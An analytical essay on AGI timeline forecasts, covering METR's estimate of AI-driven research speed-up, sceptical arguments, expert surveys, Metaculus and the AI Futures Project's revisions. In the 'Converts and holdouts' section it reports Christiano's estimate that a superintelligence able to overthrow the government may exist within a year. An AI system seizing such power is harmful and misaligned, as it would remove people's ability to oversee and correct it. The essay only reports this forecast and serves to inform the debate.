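A faster pace supports the intelligence-explosion argument only if AI caused it. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times faster, consistent with 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

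They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making every employee 1.7 times more productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, with compute fixed, employees would have to become about 2.6 times more productive to have that effect. The fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in April would be more than enough, but such surveys are poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised the survey in it for its sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR's own research had also shown how badly people judge the effect of AI on their work.

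Tadepalli thinks METR gives AI too much credit for the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but Anthropic also needs compute for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips, and part of the resulting progress comes from the chips. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is therefore below half, which would mean that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of at most about 1.4.

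If he is right, the loop at Anthropic has depended partly on buying more hardware. That would weaken the case for an explosion driven by software alone, in which progress keeps accelerating even if the supply of chips hardly grows. It would do less to weaken a forecast of fast progress, since Anthropic can keep buying chips as long as it has the money and suppliers can make them.

METR's choice of baseline may also exaggerate the speed-up. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, began to appear in late 2024. Epoch AI found that they improve about two to three times as fast as other models, and that a separate trend for them explained the recent acceleration better than any single smooth curve. METR's comparison period includes models from before and after reasoning models appeared, so its "historical rate" may be too slow. METR acknowledges that an unusually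 slow baseline could make its estimate too high.

Still, the result surprised people who knew the field well and had no wish to exaggerate. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up. The result is fairly good evidence that AI has started to speed up AI research at one company, but weaker evidence of how much.

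An intelligence explosion would require AI to keep increasing the pace of research without extra staff or chips, so a one-time doubling wouldn't be enough. In September, Chan and colleagues judged that AI's contribution to productivity hadn't reached the level needed for this but was probably approaching it. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

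After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts for an AI that can replace human AI researchers forward to 2027. Mowshowitz also expects rapid progress, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he puts the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50% and warns against treating that year as the default. He notes that small differences in how fast exponential progress accelerates can shift the dates greatly, and that METR's data on the faster trend cover only about a year.

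## What are the strongest reasons to doubt the forecasts?

Most critics of short AGI timelines accept that AI has improved quickly, but they doubt that this improvement leads to AGI, or that AGI would change the world as fast as forecasters expect. If correct, some of their objections would rule out AGI altogether, while others would only mean that it arrives later.

### Nobody knows how to build it

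Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, call the expectation that companies will soon achieve AGI "baseless". These philosophers and computer scientists point out that AI progress depends on improvements in model design, hardware, data and training environments, any of which could stall. AGI might also need discoveries in cognitive science that nobody has made. They argue that no one can give a roadmap because no one knows how to achieve AGI, and anyone who did would have done it already. The companies are therefore counting on AI systems to work out how, and the ability to write and debug code is hardly evidence that these systems can.

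Their example of the case for AGI soon is a paper by Chan and colleagues, which they say predicts that AI research will be fully automated by 2028. Chan and colleagues were more tentative. But the paper's 17-month calculation starts from the point where AI already does all the research, so it can't show that AI will reach that point.

People have often been wrong about the timing of inventions that nobody yet knew how to make. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within days, and Enrico Fermi's team had a reactor running nine years later. Fusion power has taken longer than people expected. Physicists have understood the basic reaction since the 1930s, but nobody sells fusion electricity yet. People can also know how to build something long before they finish it, as NASA knew roughly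 how to reach the Moon for years before it got there.

No one had a roadmap to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis either, yet the LEAP panel had some basis for its estimate of AI's chances on the Millennium Prize problems, and that estimate turned out to be too low. Hattiangadi and colleagues ask why machines should manage to build something more intelligent than people when people can't. The proof is a partial answer, because it shows that machines can evidently find some things their makers could not, at least where a computer can check the answer.

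A forecaster can allow for unknown discoveries by putting a probability on them. Suppose AGI needs k more discoveries, and discoveries arrive at random, on average once every five years. The chance of getting at least k of them within t years is:

P = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!), where m = t / 5

| Discoveries still needed | Chance within 4 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
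| 1 | 55% | 86% |
| 2 | 19% | 59% |
| 3 | 5% | 32% |

Someone who thought one, two and three missing discoveries equally likely would put the chance of AGI within four years at about 26%. The rate of one discovery every five years is only an illustration, and the true number missing, k, could be zero or twenty. But not knowing k spreads the probability over many dates and doesn't reduce it to nothing. Hattiangadi and colleagues call the claim that AGI is close "highly uncertain", which seems right. But they then conclude that any rational estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe must be minuscule, because the claim that AGI is close is pure speculation. A minuscule probability is itself a confident forecast, and to support it they would need evidence that many discoveries are missing or that discoveries are very rare.

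The lack of a roadmap is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure of AGI by 2028. The objection is stronger if someone can say what is missing. Sarma and colleagues describe one version, in which current systems lack both the capacity for general intelligence and the creativity to invent designs that would have it. People would then have to make the breakthrough, however well AI automated the rest of the research.

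### Language models may be the wrong kind of system

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence because they lack a world model, an internal model of how things behave that would let them predict the results of an action before taking it. He also argues that they can't really plan, and that they learn from text with little or no experience of the physical world.

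LeCun's alternative is called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. A system that learned from video the way language models learn from text would have to predict every pixel of the next frame, including the movement of each leaf on a tree. Nobody can predict those movements, and for most purposes they don't matter. LeCun's design predicts an abstract description of what comes next, which can omit such details. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that works on world models.

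LeCun has also argued in talks that language models cannot stay on track for long, because they write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer will be free of errors 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never will be.

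The formula assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake. This was a fair approximation for early chatbots, but reasoning models review their work, and agents run their code and fix what breaks. The growth of METR's time horizon from minutes to hours would be very hard to explain if every small error caused failure. Success still falls as tasks get longer, so errors accumulate, but much more slowly than the formula predicts.

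The 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3 also count against the claim about world models. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the games came out, with Opus 4.6 the highest at 0.50%. Less than seven months after the release of Opus 4.6, Astra scored 62.7%. A player who has to discover the rules of an unfamiliar game needs some model of how the game works, so Astra must be able to build one, at least for small worlds with fixed rules. LeCun's objection still has most of its force for settings such as kitchens and building sites.

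LeCun disagrees with the AI companies more about the route to AGI than about the date. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. That range includes the early 2030s, when some of the people he argues with expect AGI.

Many researchers shared his doubts. For a report published in March 2025, a panel from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. Among respondents, 76% said scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

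It is hard to say whether events have proved them wrong, because the question had no date attached and "current approaches" is vague. Researchers who gave the same answer could have meant that scaling alone would not be enough, or that systems of this kind were close to their limits. Language models have since improved enormously, but much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and better agent software, and only part of it from more pretraining. That reasonably supports the first view but not the second. The 76% is therefore useful evidence of what researchers believed in early 2025, but weak evidence of when AGI will come.

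Critics have done worse when they named a specific ability that language models would never have. Many named original mathematical insight. Each time a model gains an ability that critics said would need a different kind of machine, the next such claim deserves a little less trust. Some of these claims may still be right, most plausibly the claim that language models will never learn continually from experience.

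### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues offered a mathematical proof that nobody can feasibly create human-like or human-level AI by learning from data. If the proof applies to real AI development, no amount of money or engineering would make this feasible.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can use any learning method that exists or that anyone will ever invent, and she can draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation, such as a conversation so far, with something a person might do next. Her job is to find a program, below a certain size, that behaves appropriately more often than chance:

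Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

Here A is the program, s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that would be human-like in s. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε is a small margin above it. Ingenia's target is very modest, which makes the result look stronger.

The proof is a reduction. It shows that a fast solution to Ingenia's problem would also give a fast solution to a problem already known to be hard:

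1. Take a source of examples that comes with a guarantee. Either some small program always gets them right, or no small program does noticeably better than chance.
2. Deciding which of the two is true is known to be intractable, meaning that the time required grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the input. (This relies on the standard assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in the class NP quickly.)
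3. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. A program that beat chance would reveal that the first case was true, and a failure would point to the second.
4. She would then have a fast solution to an intractable problem, so no such learning method can exist.

Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, arguing that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. The proof shows that no method can learn quickly from every possible source of examples, including sources designed to be as hard as possible. Ingenia only has to learn from one source, human behaviour, which may have patterns that make it much easier to learn. Planning the shortest route through many cities is also intractable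 in the worst case, yet delivery companies find very good routes every day.

Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. The first is defining "human-like" precisely enough to prove that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. The second is accounting for inductive bias, the tendency of any real learning system to find some patterns more readily than others. A child learns to behave like the people around it within a few years, presumably because evolution gave it helpful biases. Proving that no engineer could give a machine suitable biases would require a different theorem.

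Guerzhoy's reply seems decisive against using the proof as a forecast. Existing models are also a practical reason for doubt, because they already predict human writing far better than chance. Their success is compatible with the theorem, since intractability concerns how difficulty grows as situations get longer and so permits success up to some size. But the theorem then gives no reason to think the limit is below the size that AGI requires. Most definitions of AGI also require a machine to do good work, which it might do without behaving much like a person.

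### High scores may not mean general ability

Test scores can rise for reasons that have little to do with general ability. One is contamination, in which the model has in effect seen the answers because the test questions were in its training data. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple rewrote primary-school maths problems with new numbers, and models did worse. Adding a sentence that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer cut some scores by up to 65%. *How Smart is Smart?* (2025) points out that other researchers can properly validate a test only if they can see the questions, but published questions are likely to end up in training data.

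By 2026, a better objection than contamination was construct validity, whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Contamination can't explain that year's best results, because nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to memorise. GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 but fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Most of the user feedback Mowshowitz saw was negative.

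One explanation is that developers can train models intensively on any task that a computer can score. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. If this is right, the trends that forecasters extrapolate cover only the easier, computer-scored tasks.

All three also worked on the most direct test of this idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and further credits for experiments. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. The human researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed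 the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The logs show that the papers failed because the agents proposed hypotheses much like the original authors', then rejected them based on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Within ten hours they had given up their most ambitious goals. As instructed, they got AI reviews of their drafts. These self-reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, but the agents responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of the model budget unspent.

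Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. Still, two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Conference reviewing is also erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. Scores as low as 1 and 2 are unlikely to be bad luck, though, and the behaviour recorded in the logs doesn't depend on the reviewers' preferences. Newer models have since overtaken both of those tested, so these results from mid-2026 don't establish what AI will be able to do in 2028.

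Agents do better on long projects that have a clear end point. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), from the same research project, describes an agent that built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. A person had to step in once, after the agent forgot where it had stored some credentials. App Store approval is a definite goal, though it takes more than a passing test score.

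Choosing what to work on has no such goal. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research by asking them to pick, from each of 92 pairs, the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even the best model's score may reflect little more than luck.

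The human figure also needs care. At first the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they had discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only the judgements that researchers felt strongly about. It reached 77% when the test was limited to pairs with a clear difference in score. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubts that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

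Fable 5 chose correctly 69% of the time when the two proposals answered different questions, and Baig and colleagues think future models could do as well as people. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. That is some evidence that research judgement doesn't automatically improve along with other abilities.

A much larger study, *IdeaTaste* (2026), had similar results. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals from AI agents with the work that human researchers went on to do in four areas of computer science. The agents were fairly good at finding the topics a field was working on but worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Matching human work is a questionable standard, since an original idea would fail it, but the agents' unusual ideas were mostly weaker. Expert reviewers, who didn't know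 which proposals came from AI, gave the lowest ratings to the AI ideas that no human paper shared.

There is good evidence of a gap, but less evidence that it is growing. The Remote Labor Index also relies on human judges, and the best score on it has risen steeply. Chan and colleagues cite cases in which AI is better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work. These cases need not contradict *TASTE*, because *TASTE* measures agreement with opinion, while an experiment can settle whether an idea works. But they suggest that AI's judgement can improve quickly where developers find a way to measure results. A forecaster who expects AGI by 2030 has to assume that developers will find a way to measure results for most kinds of work.

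### The supply of text is finite

Language models learned most of what they know from text that people wrote, and the supply of that text is limited. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate by Pablo Villalobos and others that models will use up all high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032.

The demand for data follows from the growth in compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers get the best results by increasing both at the same rate, which means that data has to grow with the square root of compute:

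tokens needed ∝ √compute

Training compute for leading models has grown by a factor of four to six each year, so the number of tokens needed to train them grows by a factor of about 2 to 2.4 each year. At that rate, finding ten times as much text would postpone the shortage by only about three years.

Developers have several ways around a shortage of new training text. They can reuse text, and Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training on new text. They can also use video and audio, or have models generate data, which works best where a computer can discard the mistakes. For example, a model can attempt a million proofs and learn from the correct ones, and there is no limit to the number of theorems it can try to prove.

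Evidence from 2026 shows OpenAI's pretraining loss falling faster than before, which doesn't suggest a shortage of training data. But the test text was the company's own code, which is easier to generate and check than most writing. A shortage could still matter for other work, because little of what an experienced nurse or site manager knows is on the internet, and no program can verify it. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan writes that "learning from the internet is over" and that AI now has to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. If he is right, AI can master many jobs only after companies have started using it for them, so the pace of adoption will limit progress. But adoption also produces the missing data, so progress might speed up as more companies use agents.

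### Having the ability is only the start

The most influential sceptical position of the past two years allows for AI to keep improving. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products, and argues that each stage has its own limits on speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades, as electricity's did, and they reject the idea that AI will suddenly take off by itself.

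Narayanan and Kapoor have had to explain what they mean by "normal" technology, because the word is misleading. They count electricity and the internet as normal, and both changed almost everything. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they also warned people who had joined them out of disappointment with GPT-5 that they might have misunderstood the argument. The theory is about slow adoption, so the strength of a new model is not evidence for or against it.

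Factory electrification is their main precedent. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts connected every machine to the shafts. The first owners to switch to electricity often just replaced the engine with a big electric motor, so they gained almost nothing. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, which summarises the work of the economic historian Paul David, explains that the gains came when each machine got its own small motor. Factories no longer needed the heavy shafts, so they could be light, single-storey buildings, with the machines arranged in the order of the work. Owners had to design new factories to benefit, and that took a generation.

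Steam was also slow to affect growth. Its effect in Britain came only after 1830, according to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, cited in an IMF article (2025). Until then, the industries that used steam were too small a part of the economy to matter much.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Narayanan cites an older estimate that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. If AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity rises by between 0.125% and 0.875%. With the same saving, a 10% rise would require people to use AI for 40% of working hours.

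Early studies of AI at work fit this picture. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but markedly worse work on tasks outside them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Research in Denmark found almost no effect on the labour market up to early 2024. All this evidence predates agents that can work for hours, and METR has since estimated that AI makes programmers somewhat faster. The early evidence also doesn't show whether AI will never do much or is still in its early years, because early figures for electricity would have looked just as unimpressive.

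AI might spread faster than electricity did. A capable enough AI might do much of the work of reorganising a business around it, which an electric motor couldn't do for a factory. New companies can also build their work around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals. Baily, Byrne and colleagues classify generative AI as both a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and an invention that makes research more efficient, like the microscope. They still expect its spread through the economy to take a long time.

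By November 2026 the two camps had moved closer together. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they still think the pace will depend on human and organisational change. In their example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years, so the useful question is how to speed up testing without making it less safe. They criticise both people who assume that superintelligence would remove such obstacles and people who point out an obstacle without considering how to address it.

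Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a strong reason to doubt forecasts of sudden economic transformation, but a weak one to doubt forecasts of AGI itself. An AI company that automates its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or insurers to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probabilities in 2025, and their timescale of "decades" would take a long time to test. Their argument would look wrong much sooner if companies had AI that could do most jobs and economy-wide productivity jumped within two or three years.

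## What do forecasters expect, and how much weight do their numbers bear?

In November 2026, some forecasters expected AI to take over AI research within about a year, while the forecast from the largest survey of AI researchers was still around the middle of the century.

### Surveys and panels

In that survey, conducted in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when machines would reach various milestones. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, strictly defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. The 50% date for full automation of labour was 2116, down from 2164 in the earlier survey. None of the respondents had seen an AI agent that could work alone for hours,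 so these figures mainly record what the field thought in 2023.

The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 is probably a framing effect. People asked about tasks may picture steady progress through a long list, while people asked about every occupation may think of the one job that machines seem least likely to take. According to Sarma and colleagues, changes in framing can move the date by 10 to 15 years even with a single definition, which is about as much as the HLMI date moved between the two surveys.

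People citing these forecasts also sometimes mix up the definitions. At one point, Sarma and colleagues attach the 2047 date to the loose version of HLMI, in which machines do most professions as well as a typical person. The researchers who gave that forecast were asked about a much harder milestone.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports newer figures from LEAP, the institute's standing panel, collected from 20 April to 11 May 2026. For this question, AGI meant a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

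The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The experts' forecasts imply that AGI becomes as likely as not in the late 2050s, rather than by 2050, if we include the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. The probability is then about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because they treat the medians as if they were one person's views.

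The question also asks about the panel's future opinion, and the institute has misreported answers to that type of question before. An earlier wave asked what share of panellists would describe progress by the end of 2030 as "rapid", and the institute reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. But someone who was certain of moderate progress might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. After readers objected, the institute corrected the wording in its report and in the post *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability that a majority of the panel will hold a given view.

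The panel's short-term forecasts give some reason to think its dates are too late. When the survey opened, the best AI could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert also gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Starting from 1.5 hours and doubling every seven months, the slower of METR's usual rates, AI would reach eight hours in September 2027. The experts' forecasts therefore implied a marked slowdown.

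Their general views have changed slowly. LEAP asked the same people in 2025 and 2026 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's next wave, which covered catastrophes, cybercrime and other dangers.

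### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and build up a record. About 1,900 people have answered its question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and in early December 2026 their median answer was 15 April 2030. The question's page (Barnett, 2020) showed a median of about 2070 in 2020 and October 2033 in October 2025. In late October 2026, the median was 8 November 2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The median then moved almost seven months earlier in about six weeks.

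To count as general AI, a single system has to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to identify it as an AI and can send it text, images and audio. Longterm Wiki lists the other criteria as robotic ability and high scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and APPS, a set of programming problems. Manifold, a play-money betting site, uses the same criteria in its copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

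Sarma and colleagues consider this an easier target than many definitions of AGI. In some ways it is, since a system could pass all four parts without being able to hold a job. But it is harder in another, because a system that could do every office job would still fail if it lacked robotic skill. The two groups therefore answered different questions, and the 2030 date shouldn't be compared directly with LEAP's 2050.

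Metaculus also asks about a "weakly general" system, which has to meet easier criteria. The median forecast for this system hardly moved in a year, from 15 August 2027 to 3 September 2027, while the date for the harder question came forward by about three years. As a result, the time forecasters expected between the two milestones halved.

### One group's revisions

The AI Futures Project publishes enough detail to show why its dates move. By the time it launched AI 2027 in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo had already moved his median for an intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028. Others on the team expected it later. One of them wrote Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which suggested treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

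That December the group published a new model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

In 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier. The table gives the median dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

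| Forecast as of | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mostly to METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered this to one year. With a doubling every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months (log2(3) × 4). So perhaps a third of his revision came from a new opinion about how much ability the job requires rather than from a faster trend.

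By August, Kokotajlo and Lifland had access to the same model and much the same data, but they still disagreed widely. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030, while Lifland gave a 90% chance by October 2070, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Lifland had moved the model's dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. The third author, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was too confident and lowered its chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

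In November Lifland and colleagues all revised their forecasts again, this time for a harder milestone. They now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. At that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

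METR's report on Anthropic was the group's biggest single reason for moving its dates earlier. The group calculated from the report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. The December 2025 model had moved the dates later because the group expected smaller speed-ups of this kind, so it made sense to reverse much of that change.

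It is less clear how far they should have gone. One of their methods kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. But the model had given the observation less than a 4% chance, so it may be a poor model, in which case its few matching simulations are a poor guide to what comes next. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues say they published in a hurry and reached no firm conclusion about why the model had been wrong. They say the modelling may contain errors, but they doubt that any would overturn the main result.

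The 1.7 figure also depends on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused. Kokotajlo reacted to the new forecast with fear, sadness and anger, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), so wishful thinking, at least, is unlikely to explain it.

### Converts and holdouts

Other well-known commentators shortened their timelines at about the same time. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects it by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board, told Patel in an interview that, unless developers slow down, there is a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, *Paul Christiano*,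 2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström was already shortening his timelines, and he writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that this interview contributed to the change.

Ege Erdil is the most useful holdout because he has given numbers. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Their central dates are more than a decade apart, but Erdil's 20% is for something close to what Kokotajlo expects. Both think a chance that large is enough to require a plan.

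Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many of the people who changed their views in November were catching up on updates they should have made earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and in his view nobody should have needed METR to confirm it.

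### Which numbers deserve trust?

Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends highly as a signal for these forecasts, because the trends are measurable and driven by hardware economics. They give some weight to scaling laws. They consider the general movement towards earlier dates robust, but put little weight on any exact date, because changes in definition and method can shift it so far.

Growth in compute is well measured, but AGI dates based on it can still be unreliable. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model estimated when developers could afford as much computing as a human brain would need, and gave a median of about 2050. Similar calculations with newer trend data give about 2030. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and nobody has shown that matching it produces AGI.

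Recent experience is a reason to move the more cautious forecasts earlier. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow. The comparison is a good reason to doubt LEAP's eight-hour date, but it covers only predictions that could be checked within 18 months, and none of them was about AGI's arrival.

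A median also doesn't show how much a group disagrees. In a 2025 wave of LEAP, a quarter of the experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The forecasters behind the surveys, Metaculus and the mathematical models all watch the same AI models and read the same benchmark results, so a misleading benchmark can mislead all of them. This weakens the argument by Sarma and colleagues that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods.

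The effect of counting evidence twice is easiest to see with odds. A 10% probability is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of a signal is how many times more probable the signal would be if AGI were near than if it were not, and each independent signal multiplies the odds by its ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone starts at 10% and hears three reports that AGI is near, each with a ratio of 3 when taken alone.

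| How the reports are related | Working | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three are independent | 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3 | 75% |
| The later two partly repeat the first, so each adds a ratio of only 1.5 | 1/9 × 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 | 43% |
| All three repeat one observation | 1/9 × 3 = 1/3 | 25% |

A person who counted one observation three times would believe 75% when the evidence supports 25%.

Something like this could easily have happened in November 2026. METR published its report, based on data from Anthropic, on the 5th. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts on the 10th, mainly because of that report. Patel published his essay three days later, citing METR and thanking Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project for help with the research and writing. Mowshowitz describes Christiano's new predictions as another response to METR, and Christiano's interview with Patel then influenced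 Häggström. Metaculus lists the AI Futures Project's update among the factors its users think point to an earlier date. Someone following all of them would have seen at least five apparent confirmations within a month, most of which led back to METR's investigation of Anthropic.

The later reactions are still some evidence, because several of these people know the subject well, and one of them might have found an obvious flaw in METR's reasoning if there were one. They also had other evidence, including the mathematical results. But most of the evidence that METR found most informative is redacted, so these people's agreement can't show whether METR interpreted it correctly. An equally thorough investigation of OpenAI or Google DeepMind would add more evidence than ten more people finding the Anthropic report persuasive.

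Investment looks like more independent evidence, because companies are risking hundreds of billions of dollars and not just their reputations. Sarma and colleagues count it as real evidence for that reason, but they point out that the companies spending the most are often the ones predicting AGI soonest. These companies use their forecasts to justify the spending, which outsiders then take as evidence that the forecasts are right.

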